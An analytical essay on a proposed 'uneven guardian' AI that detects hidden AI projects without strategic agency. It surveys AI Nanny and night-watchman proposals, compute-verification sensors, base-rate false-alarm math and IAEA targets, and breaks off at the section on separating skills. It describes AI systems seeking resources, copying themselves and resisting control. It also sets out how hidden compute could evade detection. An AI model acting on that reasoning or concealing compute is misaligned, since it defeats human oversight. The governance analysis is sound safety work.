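# Guardian AI with superhuman detection and limited general agency

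## What an uneven guardian is and where the idea comes from

A guardian AI is an AI system designed to prevent people, companies or states from building or using dangerous AI. Writers on AI risk have proposed such systems since at least 2011, mostly because they doubt that regulators can keep pace with technologies that let small groups do more and more harm. In the best-known proposals, the guardian has general intelligence well above the human level. An uneven guardian would instead be far better than people at finding hidden AI projects, working out who runs them and checking what their owners declare, but no better than people at strategy.

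### Two conditions

A capability profile is how well a system performs each of several kinds of task, compared with skilled humans. A chess program has an extremely uneven profile, while a good civil servant has a fairly even one. Three kinds of task matter for a guardian.

Detection means noticing hidden activity from evidence, such as tracing an odd load on a power grid to an undeclared data centre. It includes forensics, or working out who did what. Verification means checking whether a claim or a declared activity is as described. For example, an inspector might check the size of a training run that a laboratory has reported. Strategic planning means choosing long sequences of actions across many domains against opponents who adapt. It is the core of general agency, the ability to pursue goals by planning and acting in many unfamiliar settings.

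Write D for skill at detection, with verification counted in, and S for skill at strategic planning. Let G be the guardian and H a skilled human. The design then comes down to two conditions:

D(G) ≫ D(H)

S(G) ≤ S(H)

The condition on D is a minimum, and testers can show that a system meets it by giving it cases with known answers and measuring how many real ones it finds and what share of innocent ones it flags (its false-alarm rate). The condition on S is a maximum, which is harder to establish because a system that fails a planning test may still have the skill. One rough gauge is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A long horizon on programming tasks is some evidence of persistence, but little evidence of an ability to outwit a hostile government.

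A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated calls. A better harness can make the same model a better planner, so the ceiling on S has to hold for the model and harness together. It arguably has to hold for the whole deployment too, because a thousand copies running continuously, each planning about as well as one competent officer, could together plan more like a general staff.

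Detection and action are less distinct in computer security. Finding a flaw in a program is close to detection, while an exploit, a working attack built on that flaw, is a means of action. A guardian that excelled at finding flaws but was mediocre at writing exploits would fit the profile, but the definition gives no reason to expect an AI to be much better at one than the other.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

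Later proposals mostly start from one by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and founder of two software companies. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested a powerful but limited machine that would keep the world safe while people worked out how to handle the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines that design better machines leave human intelligence far behind. His sketch has these parts:

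- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, online and in the physical world
- control of a huge force of robots, with links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars
- an architecture with explicit goals, which selects whatever actions it calculates will serve them best
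- a set of goals that its makers program in at the start

Three of these seven goals are inhibitions against the Nanny changing its programmed goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Three more are tasks. The Nanny is to help abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity, to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, and to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. The remaining goal is to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread the other six.

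The Nanny combines superhuman general intelligence with worldwide surveillance and a robot army. Goertzel calls its intelligence "mildly superhuman," which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to apes.

Goertzel's argument has five premises. First, nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, as it does, people become less able to monitor what others are developing and to prevent disasters. Fourth, building a Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than building an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent constraint on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel treats the fifth premise as a value judgement and the other four as likely but uncertain empirical claims.

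Goertzel published an academic version a year later, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), in a journal issue devoted to the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the Singularity. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level machines give up trying to bring one about. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one way this might happen. He also allowed for a Nanny that delays the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay's fifth premise.

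In *Introduction*, the guest editor's overview of the issue, Awret (2012) describes Goertzel as wanting both kinds of constraint that Chalmers distinguished. Internal constraints shape a machine's values, while external ones restrict what it can reach, for instance by confining it to a virtual world. The limit an uneven guardian relies on is a skill it lacks, and this doesn't obviously fit either category.

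The premise about monitoring is that people can't see enough, a problem that better detection could solve without superhuman general intelligence. Goertzel brings in general intelligence to answer the objection that if someone creates a technology smarter than the Nanny, the Nanny may not recognise it in time. He replies that the Nanny is, by hypothesis, much smarter than people, and compares it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

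The reply is weaker than it looks, because the chimps stand for human builders, whom the supervisor outclasses, while the objection concerned a rival that outclasses the supervisor. The analogy works only if the Nanny stops the builders before the rival exists. To do that, a guardian has to understand the project but doesn't have to outthink the rival. This is fairly encouraging for the uneven design, since superhuman skill with evidence might be enough to recognise the project. But if an uneven guardian is late, or the builders already have a capable AI helping them hide, it has no broader intelligence to rely on, whereas Goertzel's Nanny would at least still be smarter than the builders.

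Goertzel relies on the same superiority to answer Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel replied that this applies to systems competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless someone sneaked past its defences. If so, a single missed project would threaten the world's security and also weaken the case for expecting the Nanny not to seek resources and power itself. Goertzel grants that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution. He gives "Oops" as his entire reply to the worry that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

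### The control problem comes back

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a lasting objection to the Nanny AI idea. As the wiki entry *Nanny AI* summarises it, making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals remain good for people however capable it becomes. The Nanny was supposed to give people time to solve those problems, so it would help very little if they had to be solved first.

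Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of the complaint, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, which he called wholly implausible. He argued that keeping a system's goals fixed while it rewrites itself is difficult, and that the Nanny avoids this problem by not rewriting itself much. That is a fair answer to the stronger version, but Muehlhauser and Salamon need only the weaker one. Even a machine that never modifies itself must have the right goals when its makers switch it on, if it controls the world's robots and resists changes to its goals. The disagreement is about how much of the difficulty lies in self-modification and how much in telling a machine cleverer than us what we want. Goertzel's own concession about specifying goals suggests that the second part is large.

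The entry *FAI-complete* describes the worry in general terms: a design is "FAI-complete" if getting it right is as hard as building a Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the test to oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Someone can ask it "What should I do?", and a correct answer requires everything a Friendly AI would have to know. A tool AI has a similar problem because it must decide how many resources to use and how to present complicated results accurately and intelligibly.

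An uneven guardian doesn't automatically pass this test, because the design depends partly on which questions its operators ask. Whether a certain building holds an undeclared computing cluster is a question of fact, but a guardian asked what to do about the cluster has become an oracle. Operators under pressure will be tempted to ask it what to do.

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, answered the objection around 2018 by removing superintelligence from the proposal. He argued that a self-improving superintelligence must not exist, because nobody knows how to make one safe, yet only powerful AI could police the world well enough to stop others from creating one. He saw three ways to resolve this contradiction by letting AI half-exist. It could lack agency of its own and serve as an extension of human minds. It could be not quite artificial, for example a computer emulation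 of a human brain. Or it could lack general intelligence. He chose the third and called it a Narrow AI Nanny.

Narrow AI has its usual meaning here. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. The paper uses this two-way split for simplicity and does not assume that the real difference is so clean. Turchin's narrow system gets its power from enormous amounts of data and other resources, which make up for its limited intelligence. He models it on police and intelligence software that searches large databases for hidden connections between people, and on the earlier electromechanical machines that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher.

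In the first stage of the plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the US or China, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the second, it turns the same apparatus into what Turchin calls AI Police, a surveillance system with instruments in every research centre capable of dangerous work. The system identifies the people and companies doing forbidden research. Turchin describes this plan as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but declines to recommend it. He says it could be dangerous and immoral, since it amounts to starting a war against the whole world with a finite advantage.

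Turchin's proposal is the closest precursor to the uneven guardian, but the match isn't exact. He uses "narrow" to mean "not general", and his catalogue of useful narrow systems includes programs that win strategic games and might even calculate a winning nuclear first strike. Such a system would be superhuman at one kind of strategy, so it would come close to the limit on S or exceed it. But Turchin notes that a program for winning nuclear wars would be no use for policing. He thinks the systems that would convert directly into AI Police are those with an informational advantage, so the detector does the guarding in his proposal.

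### Narrow duties and narrow skills

More recent proposals use "narrow" differently. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human ability, whose only job is to keep the peace between states. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a minimal government that does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had a very similar idea in 2022 under nearly the same name.

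The night watchman's duties include preventing invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences, and protecting itself from unauthorised changes. It leaves ordinary crime to national governments. Its abilities are not limited in this way. It "can and should self-improve" so that the ceiling it sets on other AI systems can rise over time. If it sees Russia preparing to invade Poland, it tells Russia that the attack will fail, and if Russia goes ahead anyway, it destroys the weapons without hurting anyone. Under the proposal, peacekeeping should be fairly easy because the night watchman will be by far the most capable AI in existence, which is the same answer Goertzel gives about the chimps. This proposal assumes from the outset that the control problem is solved, in a world that has basically learned how to align AI, that is, to make it reliably do what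 its makers intend.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that every probe sent to settle another star system should carry a superintelligent enforcer of a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, don't create astronomical suffering. The enforcer would hold a decisive advantage over the colony and would monitor heavy industry, the use of computing power and the creation of new superintelligences. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only the code. It also worries that identical enforcers would share any bug, while varied designs would raise the odds that at least one is flawed.

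All these proposals limit the guardian, but they limit different things.

| Limit on | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Goertzel's inhibitions against changing its goals or defying a strong majority | The makers specify the goals correctly and the system keeps them |
| Duties | Forethought's enforcer, with vast powers and a short code | A superhuman system stays within its remit |
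| Resources | A variant of the night watchman to which states give no weapons, so that it must rely on diplomacy | The system does not acquire by other means what states withheld |
| Capabilities | Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny; the uneven guardian | The missing skill is really missing, and stays so |

Some features are easy to put in the wrong row. Goertzel's Nanny has a strong inhibition against raising its own intelligence. This is a limit on goals rather than capabilities, because the Nanny could presumably improve itself but has a programmed reason not to. If that goal fails, so does the limit. A limit on capabilities would still hold if the goals were wrong, which is its main attraction. Turchin's design limits capabilities but provides abundant resources.

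One modification in the night-watchman proposal comes closer to the uneven design by splitting the watchman into several systems. One decides what action would keep the peace, another checks that the action falls within the remit, and a third carries it out. A superhuman machine still makes the decision, however, whereas the uneven guardian would leave it to people.

### Why anyone would want the gap

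The case for leaving out strategic skill follows from the standard argument that general systems are hard to control, which Sotala and Yampolskiy set out, drawing on Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Having more resources and staying in operation help with nearly any goal. A system that reasons well about how to reach its goals will therefore tend to gather resources, copy itself, break into other machines and improve itself, whether or not its designers intended this. Choosing its goals carefully is a poor remedy, because human values are complex and nobody has found a satisfactory way to formalise them.

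This argument depends mostly on planning. The system has to recognise that more computing power would help, work out how to get it, and keep trying while people try to stop it. A system that only recognises suspicious patterns in shipping records does none of this planning, so the argument is much weaker for it, even if its makers got its goals somewhat wrong.

A guardian that knows every secret and plans like a competent adult would be much less frightening than Goertzel's Nanny, but it could still do serious harm. The ceiling on S is the human level, and human-level planners have seized governments. Information is also a source of power. In Turchin's scheme it is the main route to world domination, and he warns that corrupt officials could use such a system for private ends. Narrow systems can also malfunction. Sotala and Yampolskiy give examples that did damage before anyone could step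 in, including the automated trading that contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and automatic defence systems that killed people by mistake. Their milder example is bank software that flags a legitimate credit card as stolen, and a guardian that watches the whole world would have many more chances to raise false alarms of this kind.

The other half of the motive is that guarding seems to need detection most. States already have inspectors, courts, sanctions and armies, but according to Goertzel's third premise, they are increasingly unable to see what others are building. The later proposals support this. Much of the work Forethought gives its enforcer is monitoring, and the night watchman can warn Russia only because it has noticed the preparations. But in both proposals the watcher also has overwhelming force and knows how to use it. If a guardian lacked that force and judgement,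 somebody else would have to supply them quickly, against an opponent who may have planned for the alarm.

It is unclear whether anyone can build a system with superhuman detection but limited general agency. When Turchin wrote, he saw narrow AI advancing and general AI lagging, so a superhuman detector without general intelligence looked like the natural next product. Since then, the strongest systems have been general-purpose models, which acquire many skills from the same training, so training that raises detection far above the human level may also improve planning. It is also unclear whether such a guardian would be sufficient. Goertzel trusted his Nanny to spot a dangerous rival because it would be smarter than everyone else, whereas an uneven guardian would have to rely on evidence alone, with people deciding what to do next.

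## What the guardian must detect and how reliable it must be

An uneven guardian relies entirely on evidence, so its value depends on how much evidence a hidden AI project leaves. A large project leaves plenty because it has to buy, house, power and cool thousands of specialised chips, but a small one may leave almost none. Recent work on verifying international AI agreements gives a rough idea of how large a project must be to leave substantial evidence.

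### Traces and the sensors that could see them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the possible sensors and estimates the smallest site they can detect. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Each chip and its share of the server draw about a kilowatt, so 10,000 chips need about 10 megawatts (MW).

| Trace | What could pick it up | Main weakness |
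|---|---|---|
| Chips and purchases | Sales records, shipment tracking, a registry of chip locations | Records often show the owner but not the site |
| Buildings, cooling and heat | Satellites (visual and infrared), aircraft, drones | Small sites look like ordinary commercial buildings |
| Electricity | Utility records, images of power lines and substations | Utilities must cooperate, and a site can generate its own power |
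| Vibration, noise, radio emissions | Seismic, acoustic and electromagnetic sensors nearby | Useful for confirming a suspicion, useless for searching a country |
| Network traffic | Signals intelligence | The heaviest traffic stays inside the building |
| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies, employment records | Small sites employ few people |
| Published or stolen code and models | Public repositories, access logs at the laboratory that lost them | A careful project publishes nothing, and a victim may not notice the theft |

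Purchases leave the longest paper trail. Aaron Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, authorities would start with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server builders such as Dell.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has tried something similar with public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located facilities for only about 15% of the total. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unexplained, and treat this as a rough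 ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, but they could also be split into a hundred clusters of 10,000.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the three features that distinguish an AI data centre when seen from above. Even low-resolution satellite images show land clearing, so the first evidence can appear well before the chips arrive.

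Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a data centre's power supply would reveal it. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images already show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as large data centres. Burying a line takes a long time, and satellites would see the digging. But a site that generates its own electricity doesn't need a transmission line. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on that scale, so they think covert generation may be possible.

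Network traffic is a fairly weak clue that training is under way. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but they do so inside the building. Traffic on the outside connection is modest and irregular, and a careful project can cut that connection altogether.

A builder could also scatter the chips over many sites, each too small to give off noticeable heat. The data would then have to travel over outside lines, and many more people would have to know about the operation. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a network of tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one for setup and maintenance. MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would stay silent.

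A group that steals model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can skip the large training run, so most of the physical traces in the table never appear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for states to protect weights from rogue actors.

### How small is too small

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest cluster satellites can detect is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly because of the cooling equipment a cluster that size needs. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, builders tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

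The 10 MW figure comes from open research, a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite imagery. It found every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed every one below. But only four facilities were below 10 MW, and the largest of them drew 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be a good deal lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which is arguably the more important omission.

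Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than knowing which image to look at. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch thinks there are many data centres under 100 MW, which could add up to significant computing power. 100 MW is ten times the size at which the classifier began to fail.

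Whether any of this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ FLOP, while two others allow 10²⁷. Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its peak. Then:

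| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | about 10 months | about 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | about a month | about 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | about 3 days | about 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | about 7 hours | about 10 months |

A guardian that enforces the higher ceiling has to find sites that satellites can probably see, but enforcing the lower ceiling requires it to find shipping containers.

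Detection also gets harder every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years. Better algorithms reduce the power needed further, because they reach a given capability with less compute.

### Declared and undeclared sites

Finding a hidden site is quite different from checking a declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on this distinction. For declared work, verifiers must confirm that a developer produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. They must also confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work, either on spare capacity in known data centres or in hidden ones.

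Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips, which log what each chip has done
- network taps, which record the data passing between chips so that verifiers can compare it with the declared work
- analog sensors such as power meters, which estimate a site's total computation so that verifiers can see whether the declared uses add up
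- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The other three layers are available sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The paper includes satellite images only as a supplement.

At a declared site, the verifier's main advantage is that it can choose at random what to check. Suppose inspectors re-run a random 1% of a laboratory's logged computations, and a re-run always exposes a false entry. A developer that falsifies 500 entries then escapes detection with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, even if the inspectors have no exceptional ability. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can also treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear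 non-proliferation practice does. Inspectors can't use this signal to find a hidden site, because they can't request access to a site they don't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They divide enforcement into stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to stay feasible as the forbidden amount of compute falls, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site and only a handful of firms can make the chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. But if states track every new chip, in principle they only need to search for old ones once, when the agreement begins.

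Superhuman detection seems most valuable for finding undeclared sites. Checking declared sites depends more on access, trustworthy hardware and random sampling, so a guardian with fairly ordinary abilities might do it well.

### Most alarms will be false

Hidden projects are presumably rare, which makes even an excellent detector hard to use. Suppose a guardian checks 10,000 sites every month and two of them contain hidden projects. Let q be its sensitivity, the chance that it flags a real project in a given month. Let f be its false-alarm rate and b the share of sites that contain a project. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true:

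P(project | alarm) = qb / (qb + f(1 − b))

With a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the guardian flags about 2 real projects (2 × 0.99) and about 10 innocent sites (9,998 × 0.001) a month, so only about 17% of its alarms are true. These numbers are illustrative, but 10,000 sites is the low end of the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

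Raising the sensitivity hardly helps. If the detector caught every real project but kept the same false-alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms would be true. For 90% of alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.002%, or roughly one innocent site flagged every four or five months. At that rate, more than 80% of alarms would be true even if the detector caught only half of the real projects each month.

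The number of innocent sites that resemble a hidden one matters just as much. With two hidden projects and 99% sensitivity, the figures look like this:

| Sites to check | False alarms a month at f = 0.1% | Share of alarms that are true | f needed for 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 66% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 0.002% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 6% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

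The smaller the forbidden project, the weaker the guardian's evidence and the more suspects it has. The top row roughly describes data centres above 10 MW, and the same estimate puts their number at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The bottom row is closer to the situation for a 100-kilowatt cluster, whose steady electricity use resembles that of millions of American businesses.

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches a network for intruders, contrary to what people in the field had thought. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he adds that the required rate may in some cases be too low to achieve.

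A 17% share of true alarms is excellent if each alarm leads to a closer look, because investigators would visit about 12 sites and find both projects. But if alarms led directly to sabotage, five out of six targets would be innocent. The base rate is therefore mostly an argument for checking in stages. If a second check wrongly confirms only 2% of the innocent sites that reach it and catches 99% of the real projects, the share of true alarms rises from 17% to about 91%.

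This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with power records because a site that looks ordinary may still draw an odd amount of electricity. But a cryptocurrency mine has both heavy cooling and a large, steady load, so both checks would wrongly flag it. US officials have counted 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW.

The guardian could also wait for more evidence about the same site. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how to respond to signals over time. For a guardian, waiting would use up time that people need to respond.

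### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

No detector is perfect, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has done this for decades. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets out targets for quantity, probability and time.

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to be able to conclude that no state has diverted this much from a facility over an accounting period.

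The probability of detection depends on how many items the inspectors test. The IAEA commonly aims for 20%, 50% or 90%. Suppose a plant holds 100 fuel items and its operator has replaced 5 with dummies. If inspectors always recognise a dummy when they test one, they need to test 5 items for a 20% chance of detection, 13 for a 50% chance and 37 for a 90% chance. Real probabilities can be lower, because inspectors may test a dummy and not recognise it.

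The time target depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that allows longer detection times in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

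The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability at around 1%, far above the rate the guardian in the example would need. This works for the IAEA because it runs statistical tests on the accounts of material it already knows about, and a discrepancy leads to an investigation. If the guardian checked 10,000 sites every month at a 1% rate, it would raise about 100 false alarms a month, and only 2% of all its alarms would be true.

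An AI agreement could copy this structure, but the numbers would be hard to set. The nearest thing to a significant quantity is the compute ceiling, and the ceilings in current proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Conversion time would correspond to how long it takes to turn a stock of chips into a dangerous model. With 1,000 H100s and a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about a month, so a guardian that checks monthly would have one chance to detect the training. A group with stolen weights would need hardly any time, much like a state that already has plutonium metal.

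### Looking again

A guardian that misses a project this month may catch it next month. If each check catches a real project with probability q, and the checks are independent, the chance of missing it in all of T monthly checks is (1 − q)ᵀ. With the IAEA's three levels as values of q, the chance of a complete miss is:

| Chance of detection per check | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
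|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | effectively zero |

The table shows that even a weak detector, with a one-in-five chance of finding a project each month, will probably catch a project that lasts a year. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of chips over multiple months, which would allow time for several checks. A project that takes only a month allows one check, so the guardian must be reliable on that check.

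False alarms also accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a month, the guardian in the example would raise about 120 in a year, compared with two real projects.

The bigger difficulty is that monthly checks of the same site are rarely independent. A hidden cluster with the same chillers as a hospital will look like a hospital in July and again in August. Suppose a given sensor can't see one project in ten at all, and catches the others half the time. After a year, the chance of missing a random project is

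0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5)¹² ≈ 10%

and no number of further checks will bring it below 10%. At declared sites, inspectors can make their checks close to independent by sampling at random. At undeclared sites they need a different kind of sensor. This is before anyone sets out to exploit the blind spot. Koopmanschap and Barten say that, with active concealment, nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

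Repeated mistakes do less harm when they are false alarms. If the guardian flags the same innocent factory every month, investigators may only have to clear the factory once.

### Machines against human analysts

To test fairly how close AI is to the detection skill that an uneven guardian needs, testers would give people and machines the same cases with known answers. This is fairly easy for some forensic skills. Testers can remove the location data from a photograph and ask where someone took it, or ask who wrote an anonymous post whose author they know. Detection of hidden data centres is harder to test because testers don't know where the undiscovered ones are.

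Satellite imagery offers some evidence, mostly about speed. The reporter Jeremy Hsu describes an early example in which US researchers trained deep-learning software to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. The software worked hundreds of times faster than human analysts and helped people with no experience reading such images find the sites. Clymer's classifier is closer to the guardian's task, but Koopmanschap and Barten report no human score to compare it with.

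Speed helps because a faster detector can check each site more often. Suppose analysts can check 10,000 sites once a year and a machine can check them every month. If each check catches half of the real projects and errors are independent, monthly checks cut the chance of missing a given project all year from 50% to 0.02%. But at the same false-alarm rate, monthly checks also produce twelve times as many false alarms, and the share of alarms that are true stays at 17% or lower. A superhuman guardian's first job is to dismiss innocent sites correctly, and speed alone doesn't show that it can.

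Language models could plausibly help with this, because most suspicious buildings have an innocent explanation in some document, such as a planning permit for a cold-storage warehouse, and a model can read far more permits than any team of people. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search for text about data centres that it can't locate from published satellite images, and often gets a more precise address this way. This doesn't show how the tools compare with a patient human researcher.

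The human baseline isn't low, either. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021, after the country had kept a comparatively small arsenal for decades. So outsiders can find large military sites that a powerful state hasn't announced, though this example doesn't show what share of such sites they find.

There is good reason to think machines can search imagery much faster than people. The claim that they are also much more accurate at finding hidden AI projects is still mostly a forecast. Skill at finding software flaws is easier to measure, because a tester can often run the program to check whether a reported flaw is real.

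### What no detector can recover

However intelligent the guardian is, it can't recover information that no sensor collected. If a site with a hidden project and a site without one would produce exactly the same images, meter readings and documents, any detector must flag both kinds of site at the same rate. Then q = f, and by Bayes' rule an alarm leaves the probability of a hidden project at the base rate.

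In practice the two kinds of site usually differ a little. Suppose P₁ describes how likely each possible set of data is when a project is present, and P₀ when it is absent. For every possible detector,

q − f ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ assign to any one event. It is 0 when the data look the same either way and 1 when they never overlap. More intelligence can bring a detector closer to this bound, but only better data can raise the bound.

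In the example with 10,000 sites, the odds that a given site is hiding something start at about 1 to 5,000. For an alarm to be 90% reliable, the evidence behind it must be about 45,000 times likelier at a site that is hiding something than at one that isn't. Building statistics collected by Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough idea of how much individual clues can contribute. Ordinary air-conditioning units appear on 43% of US commercial buildings, so seeing them raises the odds by a factor of 2.3 at most. Central chillers appear on 3%, so seeing them raises the odds by a factor of up to about 33. Three independent clues as strong as the chillers would together raise the odds by a factor of about 36,000, which is nearly enough. These figures are crude because commercial buildings are only a stand-in for the sites a guardian would check.

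This is the best argument for expecting superhuman detection to help. Human analysts may overlook hundreds of weak clues that a machine could combine, and the data from two sites may differ even when people can't tell the sites apart. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether the poor results for small sites reflect a fundamental limit or just the methods tried so far.

Some facts are missing from the data, though. According to the Epoch AI passage that 404 Media quotes, even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much. To find that out, somebody has to question the staff, inspect the machines or read the company's records. Better physical sensing often needs permission too, since utilities have to share their meter readings and states have to allow aircraft overhead. A guardian can point out which kinds of access would be most informative, but people have to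 negotiate them.

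## Whether detection and agency come apart in today's general-purpose models

Even with good data, an uneven guardian needs a model that is much better at detection than at general agency. Such a model is hard to get today because general-purpose models that are good at one kind of task are usually good at others too. A superb detector would therefore probably be a strong planner as well, unless its developers took steps to prevent it. But this tendency has been observed in the models that companies have chosen to build, and it looks weaker among models released at about the same time. The best evidence that developers can separate the two skills comes from computer security, where one recent model finds flaws almost as well as its maker's strongest system but is much worse at exploiting them.

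### How closely abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. His observation led to factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

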